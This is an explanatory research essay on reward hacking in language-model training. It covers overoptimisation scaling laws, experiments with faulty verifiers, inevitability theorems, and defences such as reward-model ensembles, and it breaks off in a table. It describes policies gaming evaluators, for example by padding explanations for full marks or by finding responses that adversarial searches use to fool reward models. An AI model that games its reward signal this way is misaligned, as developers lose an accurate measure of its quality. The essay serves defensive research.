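# Do ensembles, adversarial training and online updates stop policies from exploiting reward models?

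## How a policy is optimised against a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much a person would like that response. Developers of large language models train reward models because people cannot grade every response during training. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Researchers call the language model the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and whatever does the scoring the *evaluator*. Evaluators also include language models prompted to act as judges, and programs such as unit tests. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat all of these evaluators as imperfect substitutes for what the developers want.

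Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including outputs that the evaluator wrongly rates highly. Raising the score through the evaluator's errors, rather than through better outputs, is called *reward hacking*.

### From comparisons to a score

The raw material for a reward model is usually a set of comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons:

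$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

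$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

This formula depends only on the differences between scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change the fit, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The loss directly constrains the network only on responses in the data. On all other responses the network extrapolates, and the training procedure does not check how well it does so.

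### Two ways of using the score

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n*, in which the policy generates n responses and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The policy's weights don't change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the policy's own. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two distributions differ, in units called nats, and for best-of-n it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This bound is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so sixty times as many samples raise it by only about four nats.

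Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable, over many rounds. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from $\pi_0$. This objective has an exact solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The exponent contains the whole score, including its errors. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates a response by one point. Optimisation then multiplies that response's probability, relative to that of an equally good response with an accurate score,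 by about 22,000. The penalty keeps the policy close to $\pi_0$, but it does not separate real quality from errors in the score. How much exploitation it prevents is discussed later.

### The overoptimisation curve

Researchers had known for some years that optimising too hard against a reward model made outputs worse, but nobody had measured the effect carefully because each measurement needed a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score as the true reward and called it the *gold* reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller *proxy* reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and measured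 the gold reward during optimisation.

Gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward carried on up. Optimising past that turning point is what the field calls *overoptimisation*. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and his co-authors fitted the gold reward with two short formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

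The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method (this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient above). Roughly, $\alpha$ is the early gain and $\beta$ is the rate at which the gain decays. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The best-of-n formula was chosen from data up to n = 1,000 and still held in a later run at n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit made after the fact. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves turned down later. A larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one, though the experiment compared only two sizes.

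One of their test prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With n = 10, the winning answer was a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, the winning answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Single prompts are noisy, and at n = 30,000 a sentence about potholes scored well on both. The gold score rises and falls cleanly only when averaged over many prompts.

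In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same shape in methods that train the policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results, although a plain quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

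### What the 2026 re-examination changed

Gao and his co-authors varied the amount of preference data but found no tidy law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL budget of K nats, they showed that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

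The argument treats the true quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. A policy that can move only K nats from its starting point can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, even with a perfect reward model. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of m draws grows only like $\sqrt{2\log m}$. The lower of these two limits caps the gain, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. The bound holds however the reward model is built. It explains why gains stop, but not why gold reward then drops.

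The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Across ten settings, the predicted dependence on the number of comparisons $M$, $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained between 95% and 99% of the variance in peak gold reward, though for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted about as well. The five-hundredfold increase from the smallest dataset to the largest raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, so collecting more comparisons looks like a slow way to solve the problem. Aouad and his co-authors selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training a new one, and they did not test human preferences. Within those limits, the early square-root rise has now been derived mathematically as well as fitted to data.

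### Seven faulty verifiers and one exact one

Gold reward models are also learned networks, so it is not entirely clear what the gap between gold and proxy rewards measures. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) removes this doubt by using a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly.

The task uses access rules like those that decide whether a software agent may use a tool. Each set of rules takes ten features of a request, such as the user's role and whether the message contains credentials, and returns allow or block. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all and find every minimal set of features that settles a given decision. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model (Qwen3-4B), had to explain a decision in a few sentences. Its true reward was high if it cited the features that mattered and left out the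 rest.

The researchers then broke the verifier in seven ways, trained a copy of the policy against each broken version for 150 steps, and separately scored every output with the exact verifier. All runs began at a true reward of 0.731 on rule sets kept out of training. Where the table gives two values for one setting, they come from two random seeds.

| Fault in the verifier | True reward after training | Result |
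|---|---|---|
| None | 0.838, 0.905 | Explanations improved |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | Exploited by padding |
| Checks only that the relevant features appear | 0.692 | Exploited by padding |
| Checks only the word "allow" or "block" | 0.714 | Score hit its ceiling; 137 of 150 steps taught nothing |
| Misreads each citation at random, 5% of the time | 0.821 | Slight loss |
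| The same, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted learning |
| The same, 30% | 0.641 | Diluted learning |
| Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Works from rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Uses a language model to read the citations | 0.865 | No harm |

Padding means citing nearly every feature. A list of all ten features is always enough to settle the decision, so a verifier that doesn't penalise irrelevant features gives it full marks. In one late example, the policy cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and received a proxy score of 1.00 and a true score of 0.55. On the held-out rule sets, the sufficiency verifier gave a score of 0.940 at the end of a run in which the true reward had fallen to 0.667. The verifier that checked only for relevant features gave 0.974, against a true reward of 0.692. The explanations did not get longer, so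 a length check would have missed the change.

With random misreading at 30% noise, the policy ended up as poor as the padded ones, but the verifier's score was *below* the true reward. The policy got worse without exploiting the verifier, so a fall in quality is not enough to show reward hacking. The language-model judge overrated explanations from the outset, 0.884 against 0.731, but did no harm because it mostly ranked them in the right order. In both padded runs, the verifier ranked worse explanations above better ones, and the policy could easily learn to produce the worse ones.

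The direction of this effect looks solid, but its size is uncertain. The researchers repeated the sufficiency test in ten further runs with different software, a second model and several training settings. The faulty verifier reduced true reward in all ten, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. They trained no policy above 4 billion parameters.

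### Why plain search behaves like an attack

Best-of-n picks the response with the highest score. Because a score is the sum of true quality and error, this selects for both. The effect is similar to an attack on a classifier in computer security, which searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, although best-of-n doesn't aim to find errors. If the error is random noise and both quality and error are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that true quality accounts for a fraction $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of any gain in score, where X is quality and Z is error. When the variances are equal, half of any gain in score comes from error.

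Noise of this kind would make gold reward rise more slowly, but it could never make it fall. Gold reward falls only if the errors get worse as the search proceeds. They should get worse, because higher-scoring responses are increasingly unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep adding points for length long after extra length stops helping. Eisenstein et al. call the result a "semi-adversarial dynamic".

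A policy can keep exploiting the same error in a *fixed evaluator*, one whose scoring function does not change while the policy trains against it. Once the optimiser finds a kind of response that the evaluator overrates, responses of that kind get the same inflated score at every later step, and training keeps making them more common. This can happen without any planning by the policy. Gao et al. judged their models too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, but gold reward still fell.

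Ordinary optimisation is a weak attack on a reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a policy trained to find responses that the target reward model rated highly and another rated poorly. Ordinary overoptimisation fooled the target model on about 8% of prompts, while the adversarial policy fooled it on 99%. A defence that holds up under normal training may therefore leave most of the reward model's weaknesses unfixed.

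### Measuring what a defence leaves behind

*Residual exploitability* is the undeserved score that an optimiser with a stated budget can still obtain once a defence is in place. The definition includes the budget because almost any reward model looks sound against an optimiser with a very small one. Experimenters estimate residual exploitability in several ways, and their results are not interchangeable.

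- **The gap between proxy and gold reward.** *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) defines "unbacked reward" as the standardised proxy score minus the standardised gold score. This is the most direct measure, but it needs a trusted score. Where a task has right answers, accuracy can serve: in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on held-out questions after training in which its proxy reward climbed.
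- **Attack success rate.** Bukharin and colleagues count a success when the reward model scores one response above another and the gold reward puts them the other way round. Their stricter version requires a response that the reward model rates above average and whose gold score lies nearly two standard deviations below average. The rate depends heavily on the attacker, as the 8% and 99% above make plain.
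- **Training steps before quality falls.** The same researchers report that a reward model hardened against attacks lasted three times as many steps as a conventional one. This is close to what developers care about, though it measures delay and not safety.
- **Attacker's compute relative to defender's.** Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, plotted the computation needed to reach a 2% attack success rate against the computation spent on defensive training. When the defender doubled its spending, the attacker could keep pace by less than doubling, at every model size tested, though larger models narrowed the advantage. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their data and found that the defensive compute needed to push attack success below 10% grows as the 0.6 power of model size. Both results concern text classifiers,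 so they carry over to reward models only by analogy.

Under the conditions stated in several theorems, an imperfect evaluator always has flaws that a policy can exploit. Four methods might avoid those conditions: scoring with several reward models, training the reward model on attacks, retraining it as the policy changes, and limiting which policies the optimiser can reach.

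## What the inevitability theorems prove and assume

The oldest of these theorems concern image classifiers. In 2013 researchers showed that they could make a neural network mislabel a photograph by altering its pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice. These altered pictures are called *adversarial examples*. Many defences followed, and new attacks broke most of them. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved that if the data are spread widely enough, every classifier has adversarial examples, whatever its design or training.

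### The sphere theorem

The simplest version of the result places every input on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n-dimensional space. An input is then a list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. Each class of inputs, such as pictures of dogs, has its own probability distribution over the sphere. A classifier divides the sphere into regions, one for each label. For a class c, the theorem uses three quantities:

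- $V_c$ is the highest density the class reaches anywhere, divided by the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. It equals 1 for a class spread evenly over the sphere and is large for a class packed into a small patch.
- $f_c$ is the fraction of the sphere's surface that the classifier labels c.
- $\varepsilon$ is the distance an attacker may move an input, measured along the surface.

Choose a class with $f_c \le 1/2$. There is always one, since two labels cannot each cover more than half the sphere. Draw a point x at random from that class. Then with probability at least

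$$1 - V_c\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(n-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

either the classifier mislabels x, or some point within $\varepsilon$ of x has a label other than c.

The proof takes five steps.

1. Call the region labelled c $R$, and the rest of the sphere $\bar R$. Because $f_c \le 1/2$, $\bar R$ covers at least half the surface.
2. Widen $\bar R$ by adding every point within $\varepsilon$ of it. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, no set covering at least half the surface grows to cover less than a widened half-sphere does.
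3. A half-sphere widened by $\varepsilon$ covers at least $1 - \sqrt{\pi/8}\,\exp(-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2)$ of the surface, so the widened $\bar R$ does too.
4. A point of class c is safe only if it lies in $R$ and more than $\varepsilon$ from $\bar R$. The safe points are therefore the ones outside the widened $\bar R$, and they cover at most $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,\exp(-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2)$ of the surface.
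5. The density of class c is never more than $V_c$ times the even density. A random point of the class is therefore safe with probability at most $V_c$ times the fraction in step 4. Subtracting from 1 gives the bound.

The argument depends mainly on step 3, which works because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. In 1,001 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 0.03. A step of 0.1 across the equator is more than three standard deviations, so almost every point on the other side is within that distance of the equator.

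With n = 1,001 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the exponent is −5 and the subtracted term is 0.0042 times $V_c$. If $V_c$ = 1, at least about 99.6% of points are misclassified or have an adversarial example. The bound falls to zero at a $V_c$ of about 237, so it is uninformative at $V_c$ = 1,000. Doubling the dimension would raise it to 97%, but only if $V_c$ stayed at 1,000. Much of the later argument is about whether $V_c$ stays constant as the dimension grows.

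### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Suppose dogs fill the northern half of the sphere evenly, cats fill the southern half, and a classifier labels every point correctly. Each class then has $V_c$ = 2, and the theorem implies that about 99.2% of dogs have an adversarial example within 0.1. Each of these adversarial examples is a cat that the classifier labels correctly. Shafahi et al. count as adversarial any nearby point whose label differs from the true class of the original point x, so even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples near the true boundary between classes.

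*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which an input is vulnerable if the classifier mislabels some point within $\varepsilon$ of it. For photographs the two definitions nearly always agree, because a tiny change to the pixels doesn't turn a dog into a cat. They disagree in the example because the classes touch. The stricter definition is the relevant one for reward models, since a score should change when quality changes.

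Under the stricter definition, the evaluator must already make errors on a set of some size. The same geometry shows that this set can be small. If errors cover just over 0.42% of the sphere, at least half of all points lie within 0.1 of an error. Otherwise, the points farther than 0.1 from every error would make up more than half the sphere, and at least 99.58% of the sphere would lie within 0.1 of those points. That region contains no errors, so errors could cover at most 0.42% of the sphere. Expanding the half that lies near an error by another 0.1 shows that 99.6% of all points lie within 0.2 of one.

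This result does not cover an evaluator that errs on only 0.1% of the sphere, but half of all points are still within 0.114 of an error. In 10,001 dimensions, the error threshold for a distance of 0.1 falls from 0.42% to about one part in $10^{22}$, and no evaluator learned from data could be expected to have an error rate that low. We call this version the error-set theorem.

### Whether real data satisfy the premise

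Both results assume that inputs are spread out. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) examines the case where they are not. It calls a class concentrated if nearly all its probability falls in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. *Localised* is a clearer word for this property, because mathematicians use "concentration" for the geometric effect in step 3.

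A classifier can be robust to perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ only if at least one class is localised, meaning concentrated in a small region. Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. But one does exist if each class has its own small region and rarely produces points within $2\varepsilon$ of another class's region.

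Their example uses the same sphere. One class occupies a cap of radius 0.1 around a point P, and the other fills the rest of the sphere. Within the cap, distances from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, which makes the density infinite at P. $V_c$ is therefore infinite, and the sphere theorem gives no information. A flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the classes, and a perturbation of 0.01 can move only the outermost tenth of the first class across it. The sphere theorem still holds for data that are spread out. Pal and his co-authors prove only that a robust classifier exists, and give no general method for finding one.

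Mahloujifar and his co-authors had already found a way to investigate whether real images behave like this. They searched for the set of images that contains a given share of a dataset and grows least when expanded to include every image within an attack's reach. The share of the dataset in the expanded set is an estimate of the lowest attack success rate possible for any classifier whose error rate equals the original share. On MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, the estimate was 8.3%, compared with an actual success rate of 10.7% against a well-known classifier trained on attacks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figures were 29.2% and 53.0%. Geometry could therefore explain most of the failures on digits but little more than half of those on photographs. The lowest possible rate may be below the estimate, because the search can miss a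 better set. But the set it finds may not match the errors of any classifier that people know how to train, so the lowest rate achievable in practice may be higher.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of dimension directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They took three sets of pictures (vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated images) and shrank each picture to several resolutions, which changed the number of pixels but kept the content the same. They then estimated the volume each class occupies as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For the seeds, average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The classes became more localised as the dimension grew, which is the opposite of what the inevitability theorems require.

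The effect on the theorem is severe. Pixel values lie in a cube, not on a sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues have a version for that case. With a slip in the exponent corrected, and with $\gamma$ for the mean squared change per pixel value, the bound for localised classes becomes

$$1 - \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}\;e^{-n(\pi\gamma - \lambda)}$$

Successful attacks use a $\gamma$ of roughly $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$, so a $\lambda$ of 1 or 2 is large enough to push the bound far below zero. I would treat the exact values of $\lambda$ with some caution, since estimating them took up to 100 altered copies of each original picture, but they would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for the bound to rise above zero.

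Yet attacks became easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and her co-authors trained 192 networks and measured the distortion needed to fool each one on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, the distortion per pixel fell about sixfold on the food pictures and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated ones between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400. (The larger pictures have 39 times as many pixels, so the total squared change went up.) The vulnerability that the theorem was meant to explain therefore appears even on data that violate its premise.

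Adversarial examples may come partly from the networks themselves. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) applies the isoperimetric inequality to the random weights of an untrained network instead of to the data. It proves that, for any fixed input, most such networks have an adversarial example nearby, so the result holds even when the data are localised. But the proof doesn't extend to trained networks, such as reward models.

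### The open-set theorem

A separate line of theory deals with policies, so it is closer to reward models from the start. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy reward could lower the true one. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

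$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward is *trivial* if every policy earns the same amount. Equivalent rewards are unhackable, and so is any pair in which one reward is trivial, but neither case helps a developer. The theorem is that these are the only unhackable pairs on any set of policies containing an open set, which means the set includes some policy together with every policy whose probabilities differ from it by less than some fixed amount.

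One example is a cleaning robot that earns 1 for each of three rooms it cleans, while the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the proxy never ranks a worse plan above a better one. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also choose at random. Cleaning the attic half the time averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the proxy ranks the better plan lower.

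A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give a higher reward to a worse policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true qualities 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. If a policy shifts ten percentage points of probability away from the middle response, six to the worst and four to the best, the proxy reward rises by 0.02 and the true reward falls by 0.02. For a single prompt, a reward model avoids this only if its scores equal the true ones multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

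The main idea of the proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) is to compare the gradients of the proxy and true rewards at each policy. A reward's gradient is the direction in which small changes to the policy raise that reward fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and the policies before and after that step form a hackable pair. If the gradients point the same way throughout an open set of policies, the two rewards must rank all policies identically. The proof also applies to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

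Staying near the starting policy doesn't help either. In the example with three responses, the same trade works whether it moves a hundredth of a percentage point or ten. Skalse's summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, lists policies close to a base policy among the sets that the theorem covers. The theorem's premise therefore still holds under a KL penalty, although the penalty can limit how much true reward the policy loses.

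The theorem does not strictly apply to a language model with 4 billion weights. There are vastly more possible texts than weights, so the model cannot set the probability of every text independently, and the policies it can represent therefore contain no open set. The gradient argument still holds, because it also works on the weights. Unless the gradients of the proxy and the true reward point in the same direction at every setting of the weights, some small adjustment raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

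The more serious limit is that a hackable reward need not lead to harm. In the example, fully optimising the proxy leads to the best response, which is also what the developer wants. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, because it requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training moves from one to the other. The language-model verifier in the access-rule experiment described earlier was surely hackable in this sense, since it overrated explanations from the start, but training against it did no harm.

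*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests a graded definition, which counts a pair of policies only if the two rewards rank them in opposite orders, each by more than some tolerance. The paper applies this to errors in predicting an environment, but a similar argument works for reward models. If the score is never wrong by more than $\delta$ on any output the policy can produce, then no pair of policies can be reversed by more than $\delta$ under both rewards, so small errors can do only limited damage. But nobody can bound a reward model's error on responses unlike its training data.

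### The argument from finite evaluation

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using economics. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several duties shift their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. Wang and Huang treat a trained model as the worker and the evaluator as the performance measure.

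In their model, quality has N dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluator covers only K of them, with K smaller than N. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. Effort $e_i$ produces quality $g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns. The developer values dimension i at a weight $w_i$, and the evaluator rewards it at $r_i$. Training leaves the policy acting as if the weights were

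$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluator covers } i\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluator drives behaviour, as opposed to the developer's own aims. No intention is involved; $\lambda$ only describes how the policy behaves.

The proof compares this allocation with the ideal one. The ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ is lowest, at $1-\lambda$, for the dimensions the evaluator leaves out. At either optimum, moving a little effort between dimensions gains nothing, so if an omitted dimension received more than its ideal effort, every other dimension would have to as well, and the total would exceed the budget. The omitted dimensions therefore get too little effort, and true quality falls short of the ideal.

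For example, suppose two dimensions have equal value and the evaluator covers only one of them, at the correct weight. The effort budget is 1, and quality is the square root of effort. The ideal split of effort is 50–50. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the policy puts 80% of its effort into the covered dimension and loses 5% of the achievable value. With $\lambda$ = 0.9, it puts in 99% and loses 23%.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, because the evaluator must also check how the tools work together. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that the evaluator covers tends to zero. This result depends on their assumption that a fixed fraction of pairs needs separate checking.

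A reward model that returns a single number can still cover every dimension of quality. If that number equals $\sum_i w_i q_i$, where $q_i$ is the quality on dimension i, a policy that maximises it reaches the ideal allocation exactly. Wang and Huang argue that a reward model loses as much information as possible even if it scores the whole response, because its single output makes K equal to 1. This argument is weak because the distortion comes from giving some valued quality no weight, or the wrong weight, and the number of outputs doesn't show whether an evaluator does this.

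On that reading, the argument fits the access-rule experiment. The verifier that gave no weight to irrelevant citations led to padded explanations, while the exact verifier led to better ones. Wang and Huang accept that their result does not apply when evaluation covers every dimension, as formal verification sometimes can. They also note that the distortion shrinks when effort on a covered dimension also improves an omitted one. They compare the outcome of training with an ideal allocation, so their result shows that training falls short of what it could achieve. It does not show that training makes the policy worse than it was at the start, which is what happens in overoptimisation.

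### From small perturbations to bad outputs with high scores

The sphere theorem applies to a reward model if one picks a threshold and classifies every response as above or below it. Even then, the theorem concerns only small changes to typical inputs, whereas an optimiser can exploit a single bad response with a very high score anywhere within its reach. The tornado sentence that beat "sponge" in the riddle described earlier, for example, was not a slightly altered good answer. A reward model could be stable under every small edit to ordinary responses and still give top scores to nonsense unlike anything in its training data.

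Overrated responses can also exist without the policy exploiting them. Every ordinary response might have an overrated neighbour that the policy almost never generates. Crossing a threshold may also change the score very little. Text has no obvious counterpart to a step of 0.1 on a sphere, since the smallest edit replaces a whole token.

The nearest geometric result is an extension by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues to attacks that target a particular label. In the cube, if a region fills a fraction $V_0$ of the space and $V_0$ is less than half, reaching it takes an extra distance of only about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$. This distance is 2.1 for a region that fills a millionth of the space, while the diagonal of the cube for a 64 × 64 colour image is 111. A small region of very high scores could therefore be close to most inputs. But this result also requires data that are spread out, and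 the researchers found that their images were not.

How much an optimiser exploits overrated responses depends on how often the starting policy produces them. This effect can be calculated without using volume, distance or dimension. Suppose the overrated responses make up one in 10,000, and the reward model scores them above everything else. Best-of-n then selects one about 10% of the time with n = 1,000 and 99.8% of the time with n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning can have a stronger effect. If the penalty coefficient is 0.1 and the overrated responses score one point above all the others, which score equally, their share of the policy's output grows from one in 10,000 to 69% at the optimum.

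Skalse's theorem is about policies, so it fits the problem better, but it doesn't give the size of the loss or show that training will lead to it. The finite-evaluation argument predicts a shift away from whatever the evaluator ignores, provided someone can identify what that is. None of these results quantifies residual exploitability.

### What each method changes

An ensemble may take the average of its members' scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Each method gives one number per response, so a frozen ensemble is still a single function, and a theorem about every function covers it. Such a theorem also covers a reward model trained on attacks and then frozen. Ensembles and adversarial training can still shrink the error set, perhaps below the size needed for the error-set theorem to give a meaningful result.

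The theorems state that every evaluator has an exploit, but they do not imply that any single exploit works on every evaluator. Retraining the reward model during optimisation may therefore help. If the reward model changes once the policy has found a weakness, the policy may have to search for another, and the same inflated score no longer reinforces the same response at every step. However, successive reward models may share a weakness. Rotating through a fixed set of reward models on a set schedule amounts, over many small updates, to training against their average, which is itself a single fixed evaluator. Retraining can improve on this only if the changes respond to what the policy is doing.

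Restricting what the policy can do changes a premise of the theorems directly. If the policy can choose only from a finite list, the open-set theorem no longer applies, and a non-trivial proxy can be unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. If the policy cannot produce the responses that the reward model overrates, those errors do no harm, no matter how many there are.

| Premise | Result that needs it | Several reward models | Training on attacks | Retraining as the policy changes | Limits on reach |
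|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator is one fixed function | All four | Stands | Stands once the model is frozen | Removed over the run, though it holds at each step | Stands |
| Inputs are spread out | Sphere and error-set theorems | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected by a KL limit |
| Errors fill more than a threshold share of inputs | Error-set theorem | May fail if members rarely err together | May fail if attacks expose most errors | Errors move, and may or may not shrink | Errors remain but may be out of reach |
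| Proxy and true reward do not rank all policies identically | Open-set theorem | Stands unless the combined score is exactly right | Stands unless the hardened score is exactly right | Stands at each step | Stands in general |
| The available policies contain an open set | Open-set theorem | Stands | Stands | Stands | Removed by a finite list, but not by a KL limit |
| The evaluator gives no weight to some valued quality | Finite-evaluation argument | Removed if another member scores that quality | Removed for qualities that the attacks expose | Removed for qualities that new labels capture | Stands |

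## Scoring with several reward models instead of one

An *ensemble* is a group of evaluators whose scores are combined into a single score by a fixed rule. Developers usually build an ensemble by training several reward models on the same comparisons and varying something incidental, such as the random seed. The inevitability theorems still apply to an ensemble, but it may have fewer errors for a policy to exploit, because an output that one reward model scores too highly may not get inflated scores from the others.

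### Why members disagree on unusual outputs

Comparisons determine a reward model's scores reliably only where there are many of them. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, trace some reward hacking to responses that the data barely cover. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is one point worse than another still wins about 27% of their comparisons. This noise averages out over a hundred comparisons, but if the data contain only one, there is about a 27% chance that it favors the worse response. For responses unlike any in the data, the reward model can only extrapolate.

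How a reward model extrapolates beyond its training data depends partly on the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training data. Two reward models with different seeds can fit the data equally well and still score strange responses differently. Optimisation makes strange responses more common, so the models should disagree more as it proceeds. A developer can measure this disagreement without knowing the responses' true quality, and a cautious rule lowers the combined score where disagreement is high.

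Changing the seed does not change the data, however. If a comparison came out wrong by chance, it misleads every member trained on it.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose k members give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$. The common rules are:

- **Mean:** $\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$.
- **Median:** the middle score when the members' scores are put in order.
- **Minimum:** $\min_i r_i$, also called worst-case optimisation.
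- **Mean minus standard deviation:** $\bar r - s$, where $s^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$. A variant subtracts a multiple of the variance, giving $\bar r - \lambda s^2$.

The table applies them to four responses to one prompt, with invented scores from five members.

| Response | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
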